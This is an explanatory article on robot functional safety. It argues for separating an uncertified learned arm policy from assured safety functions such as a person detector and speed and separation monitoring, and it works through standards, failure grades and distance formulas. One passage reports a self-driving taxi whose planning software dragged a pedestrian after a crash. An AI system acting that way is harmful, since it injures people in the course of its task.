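# Assuring narrow learned safety functions in robots instead of whole end-to-end policies

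## What does it mean to assure one safety function instead of the whole robot policy?

For decades, industrial robot arms have repeated movements that an engineer programmed. A growing number now run on end-to-end policies, learned models that turn camera images, and often a spoken or written instruction, directly into robot movements. Nobody yet knows how to certify such a policy under machinery safety standards. One way around this problem is to leave the policy uncertified, give it no safety role, and instead assure a few small functions that can slow or stop the robot. Some of those functions may contain a trained model, usually one that recognises people in camera images.

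This example uses a single robot arm fixed to the floor of a factory hall. The layout follows a laboratory set-up at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, described in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026). Three ceiling cameras watch the arm from different angles. Trained workers walk about freely, sometimes carrying toolboxes, and driverless carts deliver goods. If the person detector reports someone in the monitored area, the arm has to make a safety stop. If it reports only a cart, the arm carries on, because a collision between two machines does not count as a safety hazard here. The paper is about the detector and doesn't specify what kind of program moves the arm. In this example, an end-to-end policy moves it, and a worker has just typed an instruction to sort metal brackets into two bins.

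### Why the same task produces different movements

*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one such policy. Its inputs are two camera images, the robot's measurements of its own joints, and a written instruction. The network starts with a block of random numbers and shifts them over ten steps towards a usable sequence of movements, a technique known as flow matching. The output covers 50 time steps. The robot carries out the first five without using any new images, and then the calculation begins again. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) describes flow matching as the state of the art in robot manipulation.

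Because the starting numbers are random, the same images and instruction can lead to different movements. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows this for one task, where some starting numbers led to success and others to failure. Differences that start small can grow into different paths through the room, because each short run of movements changes what the cameras record, and the next run depends on those images.

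*De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026) ran 30 scenes eight times each, always from the same starting state. All eight attempts succeeded in 25 scenes, results were mixed in four, and every attempt failed in one. The researchers had picked scenes where the policy showed signs of having several distinct movements available, so the share of mixed results is probably higher than in ordinary use. But eight successful attempts may still follow eight different paths, and the path is what matters to a person standing nearby. In ordinary factory practice, by contrast, an assembly robot that repeats a plan should move almost identically each time (*Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

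Engineers can largely switch off the randomness in a policy. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) explains that with a deterministic sampling method, the starting noise is the only randomness left, and engineers can hold it constant. (Some teams keep the noise on purpose because their policy goes on learning after its first training.) A frozen policy with fixed noise returns the same movements for the same pixels, which makes it easier to debug. But a camera in a working factory hardly ever delivers the same pixels twice, since the light shifts and the next bracket lies a few millimetres further over. Repeatability also doesn't show what the policy will do in a scene nobody has tried, so fixing the noise does little for a safety proof.

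### Safety functions and how engineers grade them

A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping a robot arm when a worker comes near is a safety function, but putting a bracket in the correct bin is not, even if mistakes are expensive. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term more narrowly than everyday use does, as a function that must reach or keep a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly.

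Each safety function runs from a sensor to the parts that act on the machine. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides it into input devices, a logic controller and final devices. In the example hall, these are the cameras with their person detector, a safety controller, and the switches that cut power to the arm's motors. Any grade applies to the whole function, so an excellent controller cannot make up for a poor detector.

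Machine builders grade safety functions on two scales. The performance level (PL) comes from ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), and runs from a (least reliable) to e. The safety integrity level (SIL) has four steps, of which machinery uses the lowest three. Both scales are based on the average number of dangerous failures per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, explains that a failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working when someone needs it or makes it less likely to work. A fault that halts the arm for no reason wastes production time but is not counted.

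The bands in the table are those that Lundteigen gives. The last column converts each upper limit into running time.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Upper limit: fewer than one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 10,000 hours (about 1 year, day and night) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
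| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

The required grade follows from a risk assessment or from the standard for the type of machine. For industrial robots that standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new edition sets PL b or SIL 1 for arms that weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm per second. Anything heavier, stronger or faster needs PL d or SIL 2. The Fraunhofer team set PL b for its learned detector. If a full-size arm worked in the same hall, its own safety functions would have to meet a failure-rate limit ten times stricter.

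Conventional parts meet such targets by a wide margin. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop whose controller stage contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or half a percent of what PL d allows. When a learned detector is added to a chain of such parts, nearly all of the uncertainty about the chain's safety comes from the detector.

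An hourly rate doesn't show how often a safety function is needed. Each occasion on which the function has to act is called a demand, such as a worker walking up to the arm. ISO 13849-1 covers functions that face frequent demands or work continuously, but not those that face rare ones. A hall with people passing all day clearly has frequent demands. Tests of a person detector yield a miss rate, which is the share of cases in which a person is present but the detector reports none. Because this rate is per case, it can't be placed in the table above without knowing how many demands occur per hour.

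### Faults that wear in and faults that are there from the start

Random hardware faults happen when parts wear out or break, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a camera chip fails. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of parts is steady enough to calculate hourly figures. The usual remedy is to duplicate parts, because two separate switches seldom fail at the same moment.

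Systematic faults enter during design. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. A typical example is a programming mistake, which causes a failure every time the triggering conditions return, so two computers running the same faulty program fail together. Engineers worried mainly about random faults when safety functions consisted only of hardware, but they turned their attention to systematic faults as software took over more of the work.

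A trained model's weights do not wear out, so its errors are mostly systematic faults. If nearly everyone in the training images stands upright, the model may miss a worker who crouches to tie a shoe, and both it and its copies in other factories may repeat the error. Kurzidem and colleagues found that their own detector had trouble with people partly hidden behind a box they were carrying, people in unusual poses, and people in unexpected clothing such as a fire protection suit. They also allow for random errors that stem from noise in the data. A new image a fraction of a second later can correct an error caused by flickering noise, but it is far less likely to correct a systematic error such as missing the crouching worker.

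So an engineer can add up the hourly failure rates of the camera, the cable and the relay and arrive at PL d even though the model misses anyone who crouches. Engineers guard against systematic faults in ordinary software by writing down exactly what the program must do and checking each stage of the work against that specification. They cannot write one for a person detector, because no one has an exact rule for which patterns of pixels make up a human being. The lack of such a rule is a main reason for training a model. Kurzidem and colleagues view the training data as taking the place of the specification.

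A learned detector lacks a written statement of correct behaviour to test it against. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) describes a different difficulty: the standards presuppose that identical inputs give identical outputs, whereas a learned model's outputs are probabilistic. That seems the lesser problem, because a detector with frozen weights and no added noise can give repeatable enough outputs.

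Two tools partly replace that statement. One is the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a function is meant to work, such as lighting, clothing, postures and walking speeds. The Fraunhofer team's version includes a limit of 1,600 mm per second on walking speed and 2,000 mm per second on the speed of arms and legs. A worker who runs is outside the domain, so the safety case does not cover that worker.

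Data-centric assurance means arguing that a learned function is safe by documenting requirements for its training and test data and checking that the data meet them. If the domain includes workers crouching in dim light, the data must include images of such workers, and a reviewer can count those images.

### The partition

The partition separates an unassured policy that does the task from assured safety functions that can slow or stop the robot. In the example hall, the main assured function is speed and separation monitoring, which keeps the robot far enough from a person to stop from its current speed before contact. The minimum distance this requires, called the protective separation distance, grows with the speeds of the robot and the person and with every delay in detecting and braking. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 treats this kind of monitoring as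 an integrated safety function of the robot.

The strongest version of the argument for the partition is that the policy may do anything, because the assured functions bound the harm. The policy may misread the instruction, swing the arm at full speed towards the door, or move differently after an update, and nobody has to analyse any of this so long as the arm stops before it reaches a person. The idea is much older than machine learning. A light curtain, a row of light beams that stops a machine when someone interrupts a beam, works without anyone having to analyse the machine's control program.

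ISO/IEC describe both parts of this arrangement, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment and AI inside a safety function, and they sort uses of AI into levels. The person detector belongs at level A1, where a model can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. The strong form of the argument depends on the unstated assumption that the policy belongs at level D, which is for AI that has no effect on any safety function because the designers have separated the two sufficiently. If the policy can affect the safety function indirectly, for instance by changing how often that function has to act, it belongs at level C.

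Ding and colleagues at Siemens built the outer half of a partition around a humanoid robot whose onboard computer has no safety rating. A light curtain guards the open side of the work cell, and a safety controller sends the stop command by radio. The robot also has its own obstacle stop, based on a laser scanner, but they left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable or independent it was. Established methods could account for everything up to the moment the stop command leaves the controller, but not for what the robot does next. A walking robot falls over if it loses power, and it needs its balancing software to stand still safely. A fixed arm coasts or brakes to a standstill when its power is cut, with no help from the policy. If a robot can't stop without its policy, the sensors and controller outside it can be certified, but uncertified software would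 still carry out the safety stop.

Even for a fixed arm, the strong form depends on whether anybody can assure the learned function and on who has to be convinced. ISO/IEC observed in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. Two years later, Kurzidem and colleagues still found no consolidated standard for learned safety functions outside automated driving. The prototype that Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson built reached 97% accuracy at best, with a small group of people in one fixed setting. Its task was to tell authorised people from unauthorised ones, which is different from finding everyone in a room. Three errors in a hundred images is clearly far from one failure in a million hours, although the units differ. Some safety products in the EU also need the approval of a notified body, an organisation that an EU state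 has authorised to assess products before they are sold, and its assessors need evidence they can check for themselves.

The bound may also miss harms that matter. Lundteigen's checklist of machine hazards, adapted from the general risk assessment standard ISO 12100, includes moving parts, falling objects, sharp edges, hot surfaces, toxic substances and noise. Stopping the arm when a person approaches addresses only the arm's own movement. It doesn't stop a bracket that has already left the gripper, and an arm that has stopped correctly may still be holding something hot at the height of a worker's face.

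## Why is a bounded function easier to assure than an end-to-end policy?

With the partition, the person detector has to be assured instead of the policy. That helps only if the detector is easier to assure, which isn't obvious. Both are neural networks that take in camera images, and nobody can tell from their weights what either will do. The table compares the two in the example hall.

| | Person detector | End-to-end policy |
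|---|---|---|
| Task | Report any person in the monitored area | Carry out whatever a worker types |
| Inputs | Images from fixed cameras in one hall | Images, instruction and joint positions, all but the instruction changing as the arm moves |
| Output | Person or no person | Hundreds of numbers that describe a movement |
| Correct answer | A label on each image | A verdict on a whole attempt |
| Training data | Images chosen to match written conditions | Recordings from many places, plus web data |
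| Response to doubt | Stop the arm | None that is safe in every situation |
| Retraining | Frozen in use, with new tests after any change | Frequent, sometimes from the robot's own work |

The left column describes a carefully built detector, and some entries in the right column would be more favorable for a small policy trained on a single task.

### Task and output

The detector's task can be stated in one sentence, but the policy's task changes from job to job and is given by an instruction that leaves details open. "Sort the metal brackets into two bins" doesn't specify how fast the arm may move, what should happen to a bent bracket or whether the arm may push a bin aside. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *π0.7*, a technical report on a policy from the US company Physical Intelligence. An instruction to open a fridge door doesn't specify how the gripper should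 grasp the handle, and the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt is hard to put into words. To address this, they add pictures of the desired result to the instruction. During operation, a second learned model generates these pictures, so part of the task description is itself the output of a network.

A person detector can miss someone or report someone who isn't there, and only the miss is dangerous. An end-to-end policy's output is harder to sort into safe and unsafe. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers per time step, so a 50-step movement is a block of 350 numbers. Whether that movement is safe depends on the surroundings, since the same swing to the left is harmless in an empty hall but injures a worker standing in its path.

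### Inputs

The factory can specify more of the operating conditions in advance for the detector than for the end-to-end policy, although the number of possible camera images is astronomical for both. The detector's cameras hang from the ceiling of a known hall, and the operational design domain lists the conditions there.

A factory can restrict the policy's surroundings too, to the same hall, brackets and two bins. This helps, but the policy's own movements change its next images, so a small deviation can carry it into a scene that nobody listed. A policy may also fail under conditions that nobody would think to list. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works, mostly on policies built from a model trained on web images and text. Two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, but both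 fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In a separate set of tests, a different camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

A person detector may have blind spots as odd as those of an end-to-end policy. But its cameras are bolted down, so their viewpoint can't change, and it has no starting pose to vary.

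### Judging a correct answer

Every test needs a way to tell a pass from a fail, which ISO/IEC call a test oracle. For the detector, people supply the oracle by marking whether anyone is present in recorded images, and the same images can test every later version. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a word-for-word Indian edition of the ISO/IEC technical report, describes testing human detection with a large database of test cases, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the confidence required.

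A person usually judges an end-to-end policy by watching the whole attempt. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), researchers at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi adapted their policy to four new tasks, such as refilling a printer, using less than ten hours of new training data per task on average. They ran ten trials of each task, and 30 of the 40 trials (75%) succeeded. Giving partial credit for milestones raised the average score to 90%. Neither figure measures the path the arm took or how close it came to anyone. Ten trials per task is also a very small sample. Even if all ten succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence.

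Robot policies have no agreed benchmark. Kadam and Parsa find that laboratories test on real robots in their own ways and that the results are rarely comparable. RoboArena is one attempt to fix this. Evaluators at seven institutions compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which, and more than 600 such comparisons produce a ranking. But the ranking doesn't measure how often the best policy fails, which a safety assessor needs to know.

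An assessor could ignore the policy's task and test only whether the arm ever strikes a person. That property is about as clear as the detector's task, but it is harder to test. The detector's builder can replay recorded images, because the detector's answer to one image doesn't change the next. A policy's movements change what its cameras see, so a recording soon stops matching what the arm would have done. Each test therefore needs a moving arm near a person or a dummy, or a simulator shown to be realistic. Kadam and Parsa name one project, SimplerEnv, that checked simulated scores against real robots, for two set-ups. This difference in testing is probably the most important of the seven, and it would remain even for a small policy with one job.

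### Where the training data come from

A detector's builder can decide which images the hall requires and collect them, whereas developers training a general policy gather as much data as they can. Xiaomi's researchers started with over 100,000 hours of recordings that people had made with handheld grippers in homes, businesses, industrial sites, offices and outdoors. Another AI model labelled all of it in about two weeks. A person watching it for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would need 57 years. A second round of training used about 10,000 more hours, mostly from robots.

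Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained on a still broader mix of good and poor demonstrations, outright failures, runs by earlier models, videos of people and material from the web. People scored the quality of each episode from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, so that the model could learn from bad examples without copying them. This appears to work well for training, but it makes an assessor's job harder, because finding a dangerous movement in the data proves nothing when failures are included on purpose.

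Outsiders often can't establish how much data a project used. Only 16 of the 43 manipulation works that Kadam and Parsa examined give a single count of robot episodes. Several others report only hours, or phrases such as "thousands of hours".

None of this is inherent in robot policies. Kadam and Parsa also describe ACT, an earlier method that learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, and a factory could surely inspect 50 recordings of bracket sorting. But it would then lose most of a general policy's appeal, which is that a worker can type a new instruction. A detector's training history may also be unclear if its builder starts from a network that someone else trained.

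### Doubt and retraining

When the detector's output is uncertain, the safety controller can treat it as a person and stop the arm. An end-to-end policy has no equivalent response, because freezing, letting go and backing away are each right in some situations and harmful in others. AsyncVLA, a policy Kadam and Parsa mention, recalculates the low-confidence parts of a movement before the robot carries them out. That may well produce a better movement, but it doesn't give the robot a safe state to go to.

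The detector's advantage here is smaller than it looks, because stopping when in doubt helps only if the model's confidence is low. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Stopping therefore helps with a blurred shape at the edge of an image, but not with a crouching worker whom the model confidently mistakes for a toolbox.

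In daily practice, the two differ most in how often they are retrained. A builder can freeze the detector for years, but policies change quickly, and their owners have good reasons to update them. π0.7 follows π0, π0.5 and π0.6, and the RECAP method lets a policy learn from its own attempts on the job. On its hardest tasks, including laundry folding and box assembly, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. If every new version needed a fresh safety assessment, the factory would have to either keep reassessing or run an outdated policy. The partition removes this conflict, provided that the policy has no influence on the safety function.

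### Where ISO/IEC TR 5469 places the detector and the policy

That condition has a formal counterpart in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report quoted earlier for its definitions. The report, published in January 2024, describes methods and risks but isn't a standard that a product can pass or fail. It covers the two uses of AI that the partition combines (AI inside a safety function, and conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment), as well as the use of AI to develop safety functions.

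The full scale of usage levels has six steps, from AI inside the safety function to AI with no effect on it. The hall examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and automated decisions are possible | The person detector |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that checks for dirty camera lenses |
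| B1 | Used only in development, but the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for the stop decision |
| B2 | Used only in development, and the resulting function makes no automated decisions | A tool that helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The policy, if it changes how often the arm has to stop |
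| D | Outside the safety function and without effect on it, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control | The policy, if the separation is complete |

A second scale, the technology class, describes how well engineers can assure the safety of the technology itself. They can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. They know of no such methods for Class III. A single product can span several classes. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a neural network's underlying software libraries belong in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to belong in Class II or III.

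By the committee's reasoning, the person detector belongs in Class II. The same edition works through a similar example, in which a mobile robot carries goods around a warehouse and a neural network turns its camera images into a depth image, a map of how far away everything is. Conventional software converts this into a three-dimensional view, checks for a safety violation and sends a stop signal to the motor if necessary. The committee rates the network A1 and Class II because it could list methods for each property the network should have, such as robustness to disturbed images. The rating doesn't mean that any particular network has passed those methods.

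A policy inside a safety function would also be at level A1, and probably in Class III, because so little about it can be specified or tested. In 2024 the committee knew of no adequate set of methods for that combination. Outside the safety function, assurance depends on whether the policy is at level C or level D. Existing risk reduction concepts apply to all three technology classes at level D, but at level C, as at A1, there is no recognised way to assure a Class III technology. Level D is also the only level that allows a model to keep learning after the machine goes into use.

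So a factory that wants an unassured policy that keeps improving needs level D. But where engineers can't build a reliable test oracle, the committee suggests a redesign that separates the risks from the learned model, which it equates with moving to the weaker level C. A policy that decides where and how fast the arm moves could easily end up at level C anyway, because it influences how often the arm has to stop.

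### Does "person" have a specification either?

Even if all seven differences hold, one can still object that the comparison makes the detector look easier to specify than it is. "Report any person" fits in one sentence only because everybody already knows what a person is, and nobody has turned that knowledge into a rule about pixels. The committee was aware of this, since the first open question in another of its examples, about a car that recognises pedestrians, is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image.

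Part of the objection is about meaning, and the builder can settle it by defining what counts as a person. The definition can include a hand reaching round a crate, and even a shop-window dummy, since stopping for one is harmless. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests a written labelling policy that covers partly hidden objects and the number of people who label the same image. But even with a perfect rule for human annotators, a programmer still wouldn't know how to get from pixels to the right answer. The critic is right about this, and the detector is bounded only in comparison with the policy.

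A person detector is easier to assure than an end-to-end policy because people can recognise a correct detection even though they can't define one. Almost anyone can see at a glance whether an image contains a person, so a small team can mark thousands of the detector's answers right or wrong. Nobody can check a policy's outputs as quickly when each one is a block of 350 numbers.

A builder could also avoid having to define "person". The warehouse robot's network only estimates distance, which anyone can measure with an instrument, and the robot can then stop for whatever is in the way. In the example hall, this would mean stopping for every delivery cart. The factory uses a person detector to prevent those stops, and accepts that "person" is a vaguer concept than distance.

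### How far data can replace a specification

The usual reply to the critic is that the training data and the operational design domain together replace the missing specification. Aviation regulators pursue a similar idea under the name of learning assurance. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition agrees with Kurzidem and colleagues that the training data take over this role, but notes a drawback. An assessor can trace each behaviour of a conventional program back to a separate statement in its specification, and a set of images contains no such statements.

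The committee's remedy begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of ways in which people could come to harm. Suppose it includes a worker who crouches beside the arm to pick up a dropped bracket. There are then four things to check:

- The data include crouching workers at all.
- The test images cover the reasonable variations, such as a worker facing away or half hidden by a bin.
- There are enough of these images, and they are diverse enough.
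- The detector's answer stays the same across images that a human would consider the same case.

An assessor can carry out these checks and dispute the results, which is an improvement over asking whether the model "knows" what a person is. The operational design domain has to be defined first, because without a written boundary nobody could say which variations are reasonable.

But the checks can't be exhaustive. If the domain has ten attributes, such as lighting, posture and clothing, with four values each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. The committee considers full coverage unrealistic and describes a fallback from software testing, which is to cover every pair of values. Ten attributes with four values each produce only 720 pairs, and one image covers 45 of them. This fallback can miss failures that require three conditions together, such as a crouching worker in dark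 overalls under a broken lamp. For more serious risks, the committee suggests stricter coverage, such as every triple.

Even good data don't guarantee a good model. According to the committee, a model can't learn what isn't in the data, and it probably learns what is there, though not always perfectly. Fixing one weakness may also create another. When a developer adds images of crouching workers, training adjusts the whole network, which may change its performance on people carrying boxes. Engineers try to keep protective measures in conventional software separate so that they can test each one alone, but after retraining a network they have to test everything again.

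Changes in the hall, such as new lamps or new overalls, can also take the images outside the conditions the data represent, even if the detector is unchanged. A written definition of the domain helps only if somebody in the factory notices when it no longer applies.

The reply therefore establishes less than a specification would. It gives an assessor something definite to count and challenge, but the assessor still needs measured miss rates to judge whether the detector finds people reliably enough. A general policy lacks even this, because no one has defined a domain for 100,000 hours of recordings from homes, offices and factories.

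### What machinery safety still lacks

Someone also has to argue that the data, the domain and the test results together show that the machine is safe. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, find that the machinery sector has no settled way of making that argument. Wolny and Vock work at BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health, and their co-authors work at a Fraunhofer institute for software engineering and at the country's Federal Network Agency.

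The paper's criticism starts with the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act, which set general safety goals and leave the technical details to standards. Neither law explains why a machine that meets all its requirements would be safe, so there is no way to tell whether the requirements are complete. The European Commission's requests to the standards bodies don't specify how detailed the standards should be. The rules are also tangled. For the person detector that the paper uses as its worked example, high-risk status under the AI Act may depend on whether anyone has finished a suitable standard.

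Wolny and colleagues would like safety cases to fill the gap. A safety case is a structured argument that breaks the claim that a machine is safe into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Carmakers already have standards built around safety cases. Safety cases are rare in machinery, and none of ISO 13849, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, deals with them.

Researchers also disagree about how to build a safety case for a learned function. A popular template, AMLAS, breaks "sufficiently safe" down over several steps into claims such as "sufficiently good training data" and "a sufficiently correct model". Critics point out that these claims depend on each other. How good the data must be depends on how correct the model has to be, so an assessor can't approve each claim separately. Even a function as narrow as person detection has this problem in full, so choosing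 a bounded function makes the evidence easier to collect but doesn't settle how much is enough.

Their discussion paper reports no experiments, and they concede that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They propose that an open community develop one reference safety case for an autonomous machine, in which anyone can challenge an argument and the replies stay on record. In 2025 they knew of no detailed safety case for AI in machinery that could serve as a model. The person detector that Kurzidem and colleagues described a year later would be a reasonable first subject for the reference case.

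## How does the safety layer stop a robot whose policy is not trusted?

Suppose a worker walks towards the arm while the policy is moving a bracket to its bin. A separate chain of devices measures how close the worker is and slows or stops the arm, so nobody relies on the policy to steer around people, though it may well do so most of the time.

### From the camera to the brakes

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, built such a chain around a lightweight KUKA arm that tightens screws on an engine block. With their layout in the example hall, a signal would take six steps:

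1. A camera records an image, including how far away each point is.
2. The person detector marks where people are in the image.
3. Conventional software combines the marks with the depth measurements and calculates the position of the nearest point on a person's body.
4. A second program reads the arm's joint angles, draws an imaginary box around the whole arm and finds the shortest distance from the box to the person.
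5. The same program compares this distance with the smallest permitted one and sends a speed limit or a stop request to the safety controller.
6. The safety controller imposes the limit on the arm's motors or triggers a protective stop. (A protective stop is automatic, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button.)

Only step 2 uses a learned model, and the policy takes no part in any step. The policy sends its movement commands to the robot by a different route, and the robot carries them out only up to the current speed limit. Step 4 uses joint angles from the arm's own sensors, so the result depends on where the arm is, not where the policy was trying to move it. The permitted distance and the speed limits are stored settings. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires checksums for such settings and protection against unauthorised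 changes. The policy can still move the arm closer to the worker, which makes a stop more likely, but it can't prevent the stop.

The policy also must not be able to end the stop. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its planning software began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. The robot standard has separate clauses on restarting and on monitored standstill, in which a safety function checks that a stopped arm stays still. In the example hall, the policy may keep sending commands during a stop, but the arm has to ignore them until the safety controller releases it.

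In Bricher and Müller's own chain, the speed limit comes from ordinary computers over ordinary network connections. The KUKA arm accepts a new limit during operation only as a safety-rated signal, so they pass the limit through a safety controller. The controller delivers it reliably but cannot check whether it is correct. This is acceptable for a laboratory study, but a factory would have to fix it, because all six steps of the chain would count towards the grade of the safety function in a certified cell.

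### The protective separation distance

The chain has to react while the worker is still far enough away. ISO published a formula for this distance in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. ISO (2025) moved most of that document's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot standard that covers complete robot cells. Speed and separation monitoring moved from clause 5.5.4 of the specification to clause 5.14.5 of the standard. The distance calculation is in Annex L, which is normative, meaning anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it.

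With constant speeds, the formula is:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the arm and v_r is the arm's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from when the camera records the image until braking begins, and T_s is the time the arm then needs to stop. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) lists the symbols used in ISO/TS 15066, which abbreviates the first three terms to S_h, S_r and S_s. The braking distance B is therefore S_s in that specification.

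| Term | Symbol in ISO/TS 15066 | What it covers | Example hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | S_h | The person's walk while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 m/s × (0.2 s + 0.3 s) = 0.80 m |
| v_r·T_r | S_r | The arm's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.20 m |
| B | S_s | The arm's travel while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C | C | How far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it | part of 0.20 m |
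| Z_d | Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | part of 0.20 m |
| Z_r | Z_r | Error in the arm's measured position | part of 0.20 m |
| S | S_p | Protective separation distance | **1.35 m** |

If the arm is moving towards the worker at 1.0 m/s, the chain therefore has to trigger a stop once the measured distance falls to 1.35 m. The braking distance of 0.15 m assumes that the arm slows evenly, so its average speed during braking is 0.5 m/s. A heavier load can lengthen both the braking time and distance.

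More than half of the 1.35 m is the distance the worker walks before the arm stops. The 1.6 m/s walking speed is a fixed assumption for systems that don't measure how fast people move, and it matches the limit in the Fraunhofer team's operational design domain. A worker running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m in the half second before the arm stops, so a stop triggered at 1.35 m would come too late and would have to be triggered at 2.05 m instead.

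Assuming that people approach more slowly makes the distance much shorter. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates about 0.35 m for a slow arm, partly because it assumes that people in its small workspace approach at only 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.53 m. The study used the distance as a reference for tuning the controller rather than as a hard limit, and it reports how long the robot was closer than that in each experiment.

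Slow detection also increases the distance the robot must keep from people. In the example hall, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because both the worker and the arm keep moving. Waiting for several images to agree before reporting a person adds to the reaction time in the same way.

The formula for a light curtain is simpler. Ding and colleagues give it as S = K·T + C, where K is the person's assumed speed and T is the total time until the machine has stopped. It leaves out the arm's own travel because engineers measure S from the hazard to a fixed curtain. This was not quite enough for their humanoid robot, which could walk towards the curtain, so they also had to restrict its routes and speed.

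The distance formula also works in reverse. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, use it to calculate the highest safe speed for a given distance:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a(S − E)) − a·T_r − v_h

In the example hall, a is the arm's deceleration of 3.3 m/s², and E is the 0.20 m for intrusion and measurement error. The results are:

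| Distance to the worker | Highest speed towards the worker |
|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 1.35 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.62 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.11 m/s |
| 0.52 m or less | 0 |

The arm can therefore slow down as the worker approaches instead of stopping abruptly from full speed. The speed limit applies only to movement towards the worker. At 0.52 m even a very slow arm has to stop, because the worker could walk 0.32 m before the system reacts and measurement error could account for the other 0.20 m.

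### What recognising people adds to a laser scanner

A laser scanner can measure the distance between a person and the robot without any learned model. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two factory cells that work this way. The robot stops when the scanner detects someone in the protective field around it. In a warning field further out, the robot's permitted speed rises evenly from zero at the inner boundary to full speed at the outer one.

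A larger field lets the robot move faster, but more passing traffic enters it, and each intrusion makes the robot stop and restart. A smaller field has fewer intrusions but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues recorded the traffic around each cell over several shifts and calculated which field would waste the least time. In one cell they could reduce the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average.

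A camera and a learned model recorded the traffic, but both were kept out of the safety chain. The camera only produced a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed. A mistake by the model could make the recommendation worse but could not make the cell less safe, and the companies agreed to the installation only on that condition. A person detector inside the safety chain lacks this protection, so it needs to have a substantial benefit to justify its use.

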